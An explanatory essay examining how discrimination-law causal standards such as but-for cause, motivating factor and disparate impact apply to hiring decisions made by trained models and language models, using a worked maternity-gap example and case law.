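# Whether causal language in law fits decisions made by trained models

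## The legal tests and how a trained model decides

Many laws depend on why somebody made a decision. A US employer may reject an applicant for almost any reason, but not because of the applicant's race or sex. A college that takes federal money may not exclude a qualified student by reason of disability, and a person who persuades a stranger to hand over money commits fraud only with an intent to defraud. Legislatures wrote these rules with human decision-makers in mind. Employers, lenders and public agencies now leave many decisions, or parts of them, to trained models, which are programs whose decision rules come from fitting to data rather than from a person writing them. Lawyers and computer scientists disagree about how well words like "because", "reason" and "intent" fit these programs' decisions.

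### Cause, reason and effect

A court examining a decision may have to determine what caused it, someone's reason for making it, or its effect on a group. These are separate questions, and statutes use different but overlapping terms for them.

The standard text on cause is Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US statute on discrimination at work. Under the version in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, an employer may not refuse to hire anyone "because of such individual's race, color, religion, sex, or national origin". Back and Cole (2021), in *Potential Application of Bostock v. Clayton County to Other Civil Rights Statutes*, explain that the Supreme Court has read "because of" here as a test of but-for cause, a cause without which the outcome would not have happened.

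Other statutes have the vocabulary of reasons. Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act, in the U.S. Code's *Nondiscrimination under Federal grants and programs*, protects a qualified person from exclusion "solely by reason of her or his disability". "Solely" makes this a narrow rule on its face, since a second reason beside the disability might take a case outside it. (For employment complaints the section adopts the standards of a separate statute, the Americans with Disabilities Act.)

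Criminal offences often also require a particular mental state, which lawyers call mens rea. The Model Penal Code, a template for US state criminal law, grades it from purpose down to negligence. The federal wire fraud offence, in the U.S. Code's *Fraud by wire, radio, or television*, covers a person "having devised or intending to devise any scheme or artifice to defraud". Some offences combine a mental state with a causal phrase. Under the U.S. Code's *Hate crime acts*, the offender "willfully causes bodily injury" and does so "because of the actual or perceived race" of some person, so a prosecutor has to prove both.

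A different part of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, covers effects on groups. It applies where an employer uses a practice "that causes a disparate impact" on the basis of race, sex or another listed trait. Under the first rule, a claimant causally links her sex to the way the employer treated her, whereas under the 1991 rule she links a practice to a difference between groups, without having to prove anyone's reasons. Sargeant and Magnusson (2024), in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, find the same two causal links in UK law.

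In ordinary English, "because" is ambiguous between causes and reasons. A shelf falls because a bracket was loose, which is only a cause, while a manager resigns because the pay is poor, which is also her reason. When people make decisions, the cause is usually also the reason. The UK government's explanatory notes to the *Equality Act 2010* give the example of an employer who picks a man over a woman on the assumption that women are not strong enough for the job. That assumption was both a cause of the decision and the employer's reason for it. A trained model's output has many causes, and one can trace many of them through the arithmetic without finding anything that is obviously a reason.

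### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

A protected characteristic is a trait, such as race, sex, age or disability, that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. In US law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, and disparate impact means that a neutral practice burdens a protected group without sufficient justification.

The first of those definitions leaves open what "because of" requires. The EEOC, the federal commission that enforces Title VII, describes this half of the statute as a ban on "intentional discrimination", which suggests a test of the decision-maker's state of mind. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026), a computer-science paper on finding hidden stand-ins for race and sex, describes disparate treatment as the use of protected attributes to issue decisions, which suggests a test of the program's inputs. The words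 of the statute suggest a causal test. All three tests give the same result for a bigoted foreman. A program that never receives the applicant's sex passes the input test but may fail the causal one. Even *Now You See Me Now You Don't* treats the input test as too weak by itself, since a ZIP code, surname or occupation can carry the same information as the removed attribute.

The nearest UK term is direct discrimination. Under the *Equality Act 2010, Section 13*, it occurs where A treats B less favourably than A treats or would treat others "because of a protected characteristic". According to the explanatory notes, this means that the characteristic is the reason for the treatment, and "because of" replaced the older phrase "on grounds of" with no change of meaning. The European Union's *Directive 2006/54/EC* (2006) still uses the older phrase, defining direct discrimination as less favourable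 treatment "on grounds of sex".

Sargeant and Magnusson argue that computer scientists have wrongly assumed that direct discrimination is the same as disparate treatment. In UK law, a claimant need not show a hostile motive or any intention to discriminate, and leaving the protected characteristic out of a model's inputs does not rule out direct discrimination. An employer can discriminate directly by using a criterion that corresponds exactly to the characteristic. UK courts have treated pregnancy as such a criterion for sex.

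To prove disparate impact under Title VII, a claimant must ordinarily show that a particular employment practice causes the disparity. The employer can then answer that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The claimant can still win by pointing to an alternative practice that the employer refuses to adopt. If she can show that the parts of a decision process are "not capable of separation for analysis", the court may treat the whole process as one practice. Congress wrote this exception in 1991, and it could help a claimant challenging a model whose thousands of weights work only in combination.

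The UK and EU counterpart is indirect discrimination. Under the *Equality Act 2010, Part 2*, a "provision, criterion or practice" that applies to everyone is discriminatory if it puts people who share a characteristic at a particular disadvantage, puts the claimant at that disadvantage, and is not "a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim". The EU directive has almost the same structure.

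The defences available to an employer depend on which label a case gets. Title VII expressly rules out business necessity as a defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. UK law also offers no general defence of justification for direct discrimination, except for age, however good the employer's motives. Apart from that exception, an employer can defend its model by arguing that it is useful only if the case is classed as one of "impact".

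### From past examples to a decision

Most hiring, lending and benefits models are built in roughly the same way. The developer starts with records of people whose outcomes are already known. It picks a target, which is the outcome to predict, and features, which are the pieces of information about each person that the model takes as input.

Choosing the target is difficult. An employer wants good employees, but databases don't record that quality directly, so the developer uses a recorded stand-in, such as a manager's rating or whether the person stayed two years. Sargeant and Magnusson point out that the stand-in may track the real outcome less well for one protected group than for another, in which case it might be discriminatory even before the model is fitted. Choosing features raises a similar problem. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025)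 gives the example of an employer that looks for graduates of famous, expensive universities, where some racial groups may be rare.

The next step is fitting the model. In the simplest kind of model, each feature has a weight, a number that sets how much the feature raises or lowers the prediction. A common training program starts with arbitrary weights, computes a prediction for each past person, measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. It repeats this until the error stops shrinking. If past employees with some feature had worse recorded outcomes, other things being equal, the weight on that feature ends up negative. The program has no information about why their outcomes were worse.

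Engineers call the error measure the "objective", which sounds like a purpose. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law*, warn lawyers about this word. An objective is a mathematical function used during training, whereas a "goal" is an informal name for what people want from the model but cannot write directly as mathematics. They give the same warning about "learn", a term of art that implies nothing about human thought processes. So the word "objective" in an engineering document is not by itself evidence of anyone's intent.

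The fitted model turns a new person's features into a score, often an estimated probability. A score is not yet a decision. Suppose that the model puts the chance that an applicant is suitable at p, that interviewing a suitable applicant is worth B to the employer, that interviewing an unsuitable one costs C, and that a rejection is worth nothing either way. Inviting the applicant pays on average when

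pB > (1 − p)C, which is the same as p > C / (B + C).

If the benefit of a good interview (B) equals the cost of a wasted one (C), the employer should invite anyone whose chance (p) is above one half. If C is a third of B, the threshold drops to a quarter. The value of p comes from the data, and B and C from the employer's priorities. Sargeant and Magnusson use a more general version of this set-up to distinguish two ways a protected characteristic can affect a decision. The employer might value the same outcome differently for different groups, which resembles old-fashioned prejudice, or the prediction might differ between groups. Predictions might differ because the groups really differ in the outcome or because the model is worse at estimating it for one of them. They think the modeller is legally answerable for differences that arise because the model is worse at estimating the outcome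 for one group.

### Language models and CVs

A language model is also a trained model, but it reaches a hiring decision in a more unusual way. Its developer trained it on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next, then to follow instructions. An employer writes an instruction, attaches a CV, and gets text back, perhaps a score with a paragraph of explanation. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) observes that many organisations use general-purpose models for this without adapting them. In these cases, nobody has chosen a hiring outcome for the model to predict or assembled hiring records to train it on, and there is no list of weighted features. The model receives the whole CV, including the applicant's name.

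Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, measured how names and similar cues affect the salaries that language models estimate from CVs. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, and kept work history, education and skills the same. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. The male versions got a higher average estimate in all ten combinations of model and role, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

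Part of that difference arose because the male and female versions also described the candidate differently ("technical lead" in one, "people manager" in the other). On 300 CVs where the descriptions matched, the male name, title and pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models told to act as the ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as the senior expert. Changing the employer's instruction can therefore change whether the name has a measurable effect.

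The direction of the gender gap also varies. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models as job screeners and found that GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured men by 1.92 percentage points, while the models from 2024 onwards favoured women or showed no gap. The two studies do not strictly conflict, because one measured salary estimates and the other measured callbacks. But a claimant could not safely use either result to prove what a different model did in her case.

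Castleman also found that many models do not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate or reliably abstain when two candidates are equally qualified. In those cases, something other than merit determines who ranks first, and the employer may not know what it is.

### Ana's application

The legal tests are easier to try on a model small enough to work out by hand. Suppose that an employer uses a hiring model with two features, a skill rating and the number of months of employment gap on the applicant's CV. Fitting to past records produced this rule:

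score = skill − 0.25 × months of employment gap

The employer invites anyone who scores at least 5. Ana has a skill rating of 7 and a 12-month gap from maternity leave. Her score is 7 − 0.25 × 12 = 4, and the employer rejects her. Sex is not an input. The employer invites 50 of 100 male applicants and 30 of 100 female applicants.

Without the gap, Ana would have scored 7. With a gap of eight months, she would have scored 5 and got an interview. A man with the same skill rating who spent twelve months travelling also scores 4, and the employer rejects him too. The employer invites women to interview at 60% of the rate for men, but this figure does not show how much of the difference comes from the gap penalty and how much from the skill ratings.

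The penalty may not measure anything about Ana's work. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of language models' stated positions on workplace questions, cites research that found wage penalties of up to 31% for mothers returning after an interruption. It also states that no known published study directly establishes whether people with gaps perform as well once hired. If the past records consist of pay or managers' ratings, a weight of −0.25 might reflect how employers treated people who came back from leave rather than how well those people did the job.

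Special rules apply to maternity leave, and they differ by jurisdiction. In the United States, the *Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978* extends "because of sex" to cover pregnancy, childbirth and related medical conditions, but its definition does not mention leave. The European Union directive counts as discrimination any less favourable treatment of a woman "related to pregnancy or maternity leave", and "related to" looks looser than "because of". Under the *Equality Act 2010, Part 2*, an employer discriminates if it treats a woman unfavourably because she has exercised the right to maternity leave. A claim on that basis displaces a claim of direct sex discrimination over the same treatment. Ana may therefore have a simpler claim in Europe than in the United States. In any of these jurisdictions, the employer can reply that the model subtracts for every gap and has no information about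 what anyone did during it.

People made choices all the way along, and several of them bear on Ana's result:

| Choice | What people settle | What a different choice could have done for Ana |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Target | Which recorded outcome stands for a good employee | Predicting measured output instead of ratings might have shrunk the gap penalty |
| Data | Whose records the model is fitted to | Records from firms that treat returning parents well might also have shrunk it |
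| Features | What the model takes as input | With no gap feature and the same weight on skill, she scores 7 |
| Threshold | How high a score earns an invitation | At 4 instead of 5, she gets an interview |
| Deployment | What the score is for | If it only set the order in which recruiters read CVs, a 4 would not have ended her application |
| Review | Whether a person checks the result | A recruiter might have asked about the gap and overruled the score |

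The developer usually makes the first three choices, and the deployer, the party that uses the model to make decisions, makes the last three. They are often different companies. The gap weight that caused Ana to fail is not in the table because nobody chose it. The fitting procedure set it to 0.25, and Ana would have passed with any value up to about 0.167.

If a human recruiter had turned Ana down, a lawyer could ask the recruiter why in court. In this case, the developer may never have thought about mothers, the employer may have seen only a score of 4, and the program subtracted one number from another. The questions are whether Ana lost the interview because of her sex, and who or what had a reason for rejecting her.

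## But-for causation and the other causal standards

In the United States, Ana would have to show that the employer rejected her "because of" her sex. Under the but-for test, a court would compare what happened to Ana with what would have happened if her sex had been different. In principle, the test suits a program better than a person, because anyone with access to a program can change an input and run it again. But it gives a strange answer for Ana's model, and it has further problems when a model has two grounds for rejecting someone or rejects people partly at random.

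### From *Gross* to *Bostock*

The idea goes back to at least the 1970s. In *City of Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), a city utility made female employees pay more into the pension fund than male employees because women live longer on average. The statistic was right, but the Court did not accept that as a defence. It found a violation because each woman would have paid less but for her sex. In *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, Eyer (2021) traces the modern doctrine to this case. The case is also a close precedent for a predictive model that has sex among its features.

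*Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) concerned a federal statute that forbids employers to discriminate "because of" age. As Bavli recounts in *Causation in Civil Rights Legislation* (2021), the Court relied on a dictionary definition of the phrase ("by reason of: on account of") to conclude that an employee must prove that age was the but-for cause of the employer's decision. *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013) extended this reading to claims that an employer punished an employee for complaining about discrimination.

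In *Comcast* (2020), a media company sued for race discrimination under an 1866 statute that gives everyone the same right to make contracts "as is enjoyed by white citizens". The justices held unanimously that the question was what would have happened if the plaintiff had been white. They added that a claimant must allege but-for cause when she files her case and prove it at the end. This is hard on someone a model has rejected, because she must allege what the model would have done with a different applicant before she has seen the model.

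In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), workers sued under Title VII after three employers fired them for being gay or transgender. The U.S. Supreme Court told judges to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" when testing for but-for causation. If an employer fires a man for being attracted to men but would have kept a woman who was attracted to men, then his sex was a but-for cause of the firing, even if the employer was thinking only about sexual orientation.

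*Bostock* also clarified that an event can have many but-for causes. In the Court's example, one driver runs a red light, the other fails to signal, and both mistakes cause the crash. The Court acknowledged that allowing for many causes can make the standard "sweeping". The National Law Review's *‘But-For’ Causation Under Bostock* notes that *Gross* and *Nassar* refer to "the" but-for cause, whereas *Comcast* and *Bostock* refer to "a" but-for cause. The second wording is better because it doesn't imply that there is only one.

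Ana's rejection has several but-for causes: her gap, her skill rating, the threshold, and perhaps the choice of this model over another equally accurate one. If her sex is also a but-for cause, the employer gains nothing by proving that the gap is one too.

### *Bostock* since 2025

The Court has kept this method in employment cases but has been reluctant to use it elsewhere. In *United States v. Skrmetti*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2025) upheld a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria but allows the same drugs for other conditions. The majority did not decide whether *Bostock*'s reasoning applies beyond Title VII. Three justices would have kept it out of constitutional equal protection cases, according to SCOTUSblog.

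The majority applied the test anyway and found that sex was not a but-for cause. It reasoned that if a transgender boy who wants testosterone had been of the other sex, he would still lack a diagnosis for which the law allows it. The dissent answered with the example of a girl who has unwanted facial hair. A doctor may treat her, but if her sex were male, the law would forbid the same drugs for the same purpose. The majority replied that changing her sex does not automatically change her diagnosis to gender dysphoria, whereas changing a gay man's sex but not his attraction to men automatically makes his orientation straight.

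The justices on both sides applied the same test but disagreed about which other facts change when one fact does. An employer defending Ana's model could adapt the majority's argument and say that men have career gaps too, so changing the applicant's sex would not automatically remove a twelve-month gap.

In *West Virginia v. B. P. J.* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld state laws that limit girls' school sports teams to "biological females", and held that Title VII and *Bostock* were not relevant to sports. Education Week (2026) reported that the three liberal justices also rejected the *Bostock* argument. *Employment Implications of the Supreme Court's Decision Impacting Transgender Athletes* (Scheck and Raines, 2026) advises employers that *Bostock*'s holding on the workplace still stands. A claimant can therefore rely on it against an employer's hiring model, but its use against a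 state university's admissions model is less certain.

### Causal phrases by strength

Congress has used other causal phrases besides "because of". The table runs from the hardest to prove to the easiest.

| Phrase | Where it appears | What the claimant must show | What that would take with a model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "solely by reason of" | Section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act | Read literally, that disability was the only cause | Nothing else about the applicant contributed to the rejection |
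| "by reason of" | Civil suits under RICO, the federal racketeering statute | But-for cause, plus a sufficiently direct link (proximate cause) | Without the unlawful use of the model there would have been no loss, and the loss followed directly |
| "because of" | Title VII and the age discrimination statute | But-for cause | Changing the characteristic changes the output |
| "motivating factor" | Title VII, as an alternative since 1991 | The characteristic played a part, even if the outcome would have been the same | The characteristic lowered the score, even if the applicant would have failed anyway |
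| "contributing factor" | The Sarbanes-Oxley Act's protection for whistleblowers | The employee's report of wrongdoing played some part, whatever the employer's motive | Some trace of the report in the employee's data lowered the score |

Read literally, "solely" would defeat almost any claim against a scoring model, because a score depends on all the features together. Suppose an applicant has a skill rating of 7, the model subtracts 3 points for a disability, and the passing score is 5. The applicant fails, but would have passed with a skill rating of 8, so the disability was not the only cause. A court could avoid this result by considering only the features that lowered the applicant's score.

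RICO lets people sue for losses to their business or property "by reason of" a pattern of crimes such as fraud. In *Gross*, the Court treated "because of" and "by reason of" as synonyms, but in *Holmes v. Securities Investor Protection Corporation* (1992) it had held that the RICO phrase also requires proximate cause. If a company uses a language model to write fraudulent invoices, a customer who pays one has a direct loss, but the customer's landlord probably does not if the customer then fails to pay rent.

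Under the "motivating factor" standard, Bavli explains, a claimant cannot get damages or an order to hire her if the employer proves that it would have made the same decision anyway. She can still get a declaration that the employer broke the law, some kinds of injunction and some of her legal fees. These limits may matter less when a model made the decision, since an order to change the model would help every later applicant.

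*Babb v. Wilkie* (2020) has an example that is practically a small model. An employer awards promotion points. A 55-year-old earns 85 but loses 5 for his age, leaving him with 80, while a 35-year-old earns 90. The older man would have lost even without the deduction, so his age is not a but-for cause of the result. Under most statutes he would get no damages. *Babb* was about federal employees, whose age discrimination statute requires decisions "free from any discrimination", and the Court held that the deduction alone would violate it. He would still have to prove but-for cause to get back pay.

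Bavli criticizes the motivating-factor test because it has no clear meaning and leaves jurors to rely on intuition. The test could be more precise when applied to a model, because a tester can measure whether a feature changes the score. It could also be too easy to satisfy, because even a feature with a weight of 0.001 changes the score. Someone would still have to argue that a weight can "motivate" a decision.

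The "contributing factor" standard avoids that last problem. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at UBS, complained that colleagues were pressing him to slant his reports, and UBS later dismissed him. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he had to prove that his complaint contributed to the dismissal, but not that UBS acted with retaliatory intent. Once an employee proves this, the employer has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same thing without the complaint.

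The trial judge in Murray's case had told jurors that it was enough if the complaint tended to affect the decision in any way. In 2025 the federal appeals court in New York threw out the verdict over that instruction, because a factor that tends to affect decisions may not have affected this one. The same distinction complicates claims over decisions made by models whose output is partly random.

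### No field to change

To apply *Bostock*'s method to Ana's file, a tester would look for an entry for sex to change, find none, and get a score of 4 again. This result proves very little, because the program would pass the test for every applicant, even if the developer had chosen the gap penalty to keep mothers out. An employer might still present it as proof that sex was not a cause.

The alternative is to change Ana's sex instead of her file, and work out what file she would have had as a man. Her sex was a but-for cause if that file would have had no gap and so scored 7, but not if it would have had the same gap and scored 4. Lawyers and philosophers disagree about how to decide what else in her life would have been different.

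Eyer discusses an example, taken from two critics of *Bostock*, that an employer could use against Ana. Libby, a member of the Libertarian Party, stops at a party meeting on her way to a restaurant and arrives just after the last table has gone. She would have had a table but for her party membership, yet nobody would accuse the restaurant of discriminating against Libertarians. Eyer answers that the membership has to be an "internal" cause, meaning that the restaurant did something it would not have done but for Libby's politics. Libby's politics only affected when she arrived.

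The employer would argue that Ana is in Libby's position, because her sex explains why she has a gap but the model treats everyone's gap alike. But Ana's gap penalty may reflect how managers rated women who came back from maternity leave, while the restaurant's first-come, first-served rule has nothing to do with Libertarians. If so, the sex of those women may be a but-for cause of the −0.25. To test this, someone would have to refit the model to records of how the same managers would have rated men with the same gaps, and no such records exist.

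### A gap and a missing certificate

Now suppose that the employer adds a filter that rejects anyone who lacks a certain certificate, and that Ana lacks it. There are four possible combinations:

| | No certificate | Certificate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12-month gap | Rejected (Ana) | Rejected, with a score of 4 |
| No gap | Rejected | Invited, with a score of 7 |

Without the gap, she would still be rejected for lacking the certificate, and with the certificate, she would still be rejected for her score. So neither the gap nor the missing certificate is a but-for cause of her rejection, although together they plainly produced it. Tort lawyers have long known this problem from cases where two fires, each big enough to burn down a house, reach it together. The problem benefits employers, because a company that adds enough independent filters can ensure that no single feature is a but-for cause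 of most rejections.

Many tort scholars handle cases like Ana's with the NESS test, which stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A factor is a cause if it belongs to a set of actual conditions that was enough to produce the outcome but would not have been enough without that factor. Ana's skill rating of 7, her gap, the scoring rule and the threshold form one such set, because together they guarantee a rejection. Without the gap, the rest of the set gives a score of 7 and an invitation, so the gap is a cause. The missing certificate is also a cause, because it guarantees a rejection when combined with the certificate rule.

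Bavli wants Congress to write a "fortified" version of this test into the discrimination statutes. A protected characteristic would count as a cause if it was a but-for cause, or if it would have been one without some other factor or combination of factors. In the *Babb* example, if the two men's scores had otherwise been equal, the older man would have lost the promotion because of the five-point deduction. Age therefore counts as a cause under this test, and Bavli would let him claim the same remedies as anyone who proves but-for cause.

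Bavli fortifies the but-for test by requiring that the characteristic come into play before the outcome is fixed. Bavli's example is Max, a sexist who has no job himself and none to offer. A woman named Diana asks him for work as a delivery driver. If Max had been hiring, he would have turned her down because of her sex, so under a loose version of the test her sex is a cause of her not getting a job. Bavli's requirement rules this out because there was already no job when Max noticed her sex. The same goes for an applicant for a driving job who has no licence.

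With software, this makes the result depend on the order of the steps. If the certificate filter runs first and discards Ana's file, the program never computes her score, and the gap comes too late to be a cause. If the scoring runs first, the gap causes the rejection and the missing certificate comes too late. If the program checks both at once, neither comes first. A developer can rearrange these steps without changing who gets an interview, so it would be odd if their order decided who had a legal claim. Bavli makes a better practical suggestion, that claimants should have to show at the outset that there was a vacancy and that they met its minimum requirements. The dispute would then be about whether the job really needs the certificate.

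The test also becomes very broad when a model has many features. For example, an applicant with a skill rating of 8 who loses 2 points for each of three features scores 2, below a threshold of 5. Removing one penalty raises her score to 4, which still fails, and removing two raises it to 6, which passes. No single penalty is a but-for cause, but under Bavli's test all three are causes, which seems right. In a model with a thousand small penalties, though, one can nearly always find some combination to remove that leaves the applicant so close to the threshold that a tiny penalty decides the outcome. Almost everything the model counted against a rejected applicant then becomes a cause of the rejection. Bavli would allow courts to divide damages, which softens the consequences, but for large models his test ends up close to the motivating-factor test he wants to replace.

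### A model that answers partly at random

Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, because the program picks each word partly at random. Suppose a model rejects a CV in 50 of 100 runs under a woman's name and in 40 of 100 under a man's name, with everything else the same. An employer runs the model once, under the woman's name, and it rejects her. How likely is it that the model would not have rejected her under a man's name?

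Imagine knowing what the model would have done under both names in each of the 100 runs, with the same luck. Let *a* be the number of runs in which it rejects her under either name, *b* the number in which it rejects her only under the woman's name, and *c* the number in which it rejects her only under the man's name. Then

a + b = 50 and a + c = 40, so b = 10 + c.

The name made the difference to a rejection only in the *b* runs, so the chance that it did so in her case is b/50. If switching to the man's name can only help, then *c* is zero, *b* is 10, and the chance is 10/50, or 20%. If the switch sometimes hurts, *c* is above zero and the chance is higher. For example, if *c* is 20, the chance is 30/50, or 60%. These figures alone are consistent with any chance from 20% to 100%.

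In a civil case the claimant normally has to prove her point on the balance of probabilities, meaning more likely than not, so a 20% probability is too low. If switching from the woman's name to the man's can only help her, she meets this standard only if the model rejects her more than twice as often under the woman's name as under the man's. Claimants who blame a drug or chemical for an illness have faced the same threshold. In 1995 a federal appeals court rejected claims over the morning-sickness drug Bendectin because the evidence did not show that it had more than doubled the risk of birth defects.

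The model accepts the CV in 60 runs out of 100 under the man's name and in 50 out of 100 under her own. Most of the 60% therefore comes from running the model a second time, whichever name is used. Her lawyer might argue from the 60% alone that she would probably have got an interview under the man's name, but that would treat the effect of the rerun as an effect of the name.

An engineer who recorded the random numbers behind the original run could replay it with the man's name, which nobody can do with a human recruiter. The replay would give a definite answer, but that answer can depend on how the software converts random numbers into words, and another equally good conversion might reverse it.

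Testing can show that a model treats women's names worse even when no individual woman can prove her case. One hundred runs per name would not be enough, since a difference of ten or more would occur by luck about one time in six even if the name had no effect. But if a tester runs the model 10,000 times under each name and the rejection rates stay at 50% for the woman's name and 40% for the man's, luck is not a plausible explanation. If 10,000 similar women apply, the model rejects 5,000 of them, and at least 1,000 of those would have got through under a man's name. If switching to a man's name can only help, each of the 5,000 has a 20% chance of being one of the 1,000, which is too low for any of them to win.

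US law has some ways around this. Eyer explains that in cases about an employer's general practice, courts compare actual results with expected ones. If half the qualified applicants for 100 teaching jobs are Black but only 10 of the people hired are, the shortfall of 40 is itself evidence of disparate treatment, and nobody has to identify which 40 people lost out. A court could also treat the lost chance as the injury. Krishnamurthi (2022), in *Not the Standard You're Looking For*, cites a 2007 appeals court decision for the view that a claimant need only show the loss of a chance at fair hiring, and that the court then puts a value on that chance when it sets damages. In this example the loss is ten percentage points.

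The burden of proof may matter even more. If the chance that the name made the difference is between 20% and 100%, then the chance that the model would have rejected her anyway is between 0% and 80%. Without further evidence about *c*, neither side can prove its case, so whoever has the burden loses. Under "because of", the claimant has the burden. Once a claimant has proved a motivating factor, the employer can escape damages only by showing that the outcome would have been the same. If the employer can establish that switching names only ever helps, the chance that she would have been rejected anyway is 80%, which is enough under Title VII but might not count as clear and convincing evidence under the rule in *Murray*.

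### Eyer and Krishnamurthi

Eyer wants courts to treat but-for cause as the core of discrimination law. Judges worked out much of the doctrine in the 1960s and 1970s, when people generally assumed that discrimination was conscious. They used "disparate treatment" and "intentional discrimination" interchangeably, but Eyer argues that the two differ. A company that promotes men because they look like "management material" treats women worse because of their sex, whether or not its managers notice. Courts never settled which of the two they were looking for, and in the meantime they developed extra rules, such as disregarding a manager's bigoted comments as "stray remarks". Dismissals before trial make up 86% of litigated outcomes in discrimination cases. She thinks that the but-for test, as a plain factual question, would clear away many of these rules and that claimants would no longer need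 to identify a particular person who discriminated.

Her examples involve human decision-makers, but the argument is, if anything, stronger for models, because when a model rejects someone, there may be no human decision-maker at either the developer or the employer.

Eyer concedes that *Bostock* kept an intent requirement, but she reads it as requiring only that the employer intend the adverse action, not that it be aware sex played a role. Krishnamurthi finds this unclear and worries that if the employer only has to act voluntarily, disparate treatment might become indistinguishable from disparate impact. Models make this worry more pressing because an employer that adopts one intends to reject everyone who scores below the threshold. The intent requirement, as Eyer reads it, would therefore exclude few rejections other than those caused by software faults.

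Krishnamurthi, like Eyer, wants stronger protection, but he thinks the but-for test is a bad way to get it. He points out that *Bostock*'s method changes more than one thing. Replacing a gay man with a woman who is attracted to men changes the employee's orientation as well as the employee's sex. One could equally compare him with a gay woman, whom the employer would also have fired. Krishnamurthi would choose between these comparisons by holding fixed whatever is known to have motivated the employer. That rule does not help with a model until someone decides what, if anything, counts as the model's motives.

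He also argues that the test misses obvious discrimination. If an employer fires all bisexual employees, a bisexual man would still have been fired had he been a bisexual woman, so his sex was not a but-for cause. The test would also miss discrimination by video-interview software that gave a low score to anyone whose sex it could not classify from their appearance, because an applicant of a different sex with the same face would get the same low score.

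In other cases the but-for test covers too much. A white applicant states on an optional form that he is Black, gets the job, and loses it when the employer discovers the lie. Had he been Black, the statement would have been true and he would still have the job, so his race was a but-for cause of the firing. The test would give the same result for an automated check that compares application forms with official records, whenever someone lied about their race. Krishnamurthi notes that tort law requires proximate cause as well as but-for cause. He expects the but-for test alone to threaten affirmative action too. Eyer gives this concern less weight because the courts already disfavour programmes that classify people by race.

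Eyer's distinction between internal and external causes might resolve the case of the liar. The employer objected to a false statement, and race mattered only because it made the statement false. But a court that reasons this way has to examine what the employer objected to, and the but-for test was supposed to make that unnecessary.

Krishnamurthi would instead have judges weigh the text of the statute, its purposes, past practice and shared moral commitments in each case. A judge can do this after the event, but a developer can't do it beforehand to find out whether a model is lawful. The developer can, however, run a but-for comparison thousands of times in an afternoon. How reliable that comparison is depends on the choice of what to change, and because Ana's model has no field for sex, that choice would decide her case.

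## What it means to change a person's race or sex in a counterfactual

Ana's score stays at 4 if a tester changes only her sex, but rises to 7 if the tester also removes her maternity leave. Whether her sex is a but-for cause of her score therefore depends on which change the tester makes.

Xiang (2021), in *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias*, separates the question of whether a woman would have got a job if she had been born male from the question of whether she would have got it if the company had perceived her to be a man. The question about birth is much harder, because someone born male might have studied something else, done different work or never gone to college. Some people would say that he would not be the same person.

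Judges often write as if there were only one question. In *Carson v. Bethlehem Steel*, a federal appeals court asked whether the employer would have done the same if the employee had been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of causal diagrams, cites this sentence to support his theory of discrimination, according to an essay in Phenomenal World (2019). His critics reply that everything else cannot stay the same when race or sex changes.

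### The constructivist objection

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, starts from the statisticians' definition of a cause. Let Yₜ(u) be the outcome for a person u who receives some treatment, and Y꜀(u) the outcome for the same person without it. The effect of the treatment on that person is

Yₜ(u) − Y꜀(u).

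A counterfactual about aspirin makes sense because the same person with the same headache can take the pill or not. Treating race this way requires imagining the same applicant as Black and as white and calling the difference in outcome discrimination.

The subtraction only works if the treatment can change while the person, including her past, stays the same. Kohler-Hausmann gives an example where this fails, in which someone asks how Washington's Metro ridership would have differed if Hillary Clinton had taken office in January 2017 instead of Donald Trump. Many earlier events would have had to go differently for Clinton to take office, so it isn't possible to change only who became president.

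Her next premise is the constructivist view of race, which she thinks most academics and judges profess. On this view, racial categories came out of slavery, colonisation, immigration law and segregation, and they consist of the social meanings and unequal positions that this history produced, not biological facts. Skin colour and names are only signs of the category.

If both premises are right, changing an applicant's race means changing her schooling, her neighbourhood and much else, so a researcher who changes only the sign of race has not changed the applicant's race. The facts left unchanged also take on a different meaning. Two CVs can list the same high school diploma, but because American schools are segregated and unequal, an employer may read the diploma differently depending on the applicant's race.

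Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to causal diagrams, in which arrows run from "sex" to its supposed effects. These diagrams assume modularity, meaning that one arrow can be changed without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think this assumption fails when a feature is part of what makes up the category rather than an effect of it. The papacy, for example, is part of what Catholicism is, not an effect of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. They argue that the association of mathematics with men is likewise part of what sex is as a social category.

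They also ask why anyone would care about sex apart from all this. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes is irrational and perhaps cruel, but nobody has passed a law against it, because earlobes do not affect people's standing in society. On this view, it is strange for a court to look for the effect of Ana's sex separate from things like maternity leave.

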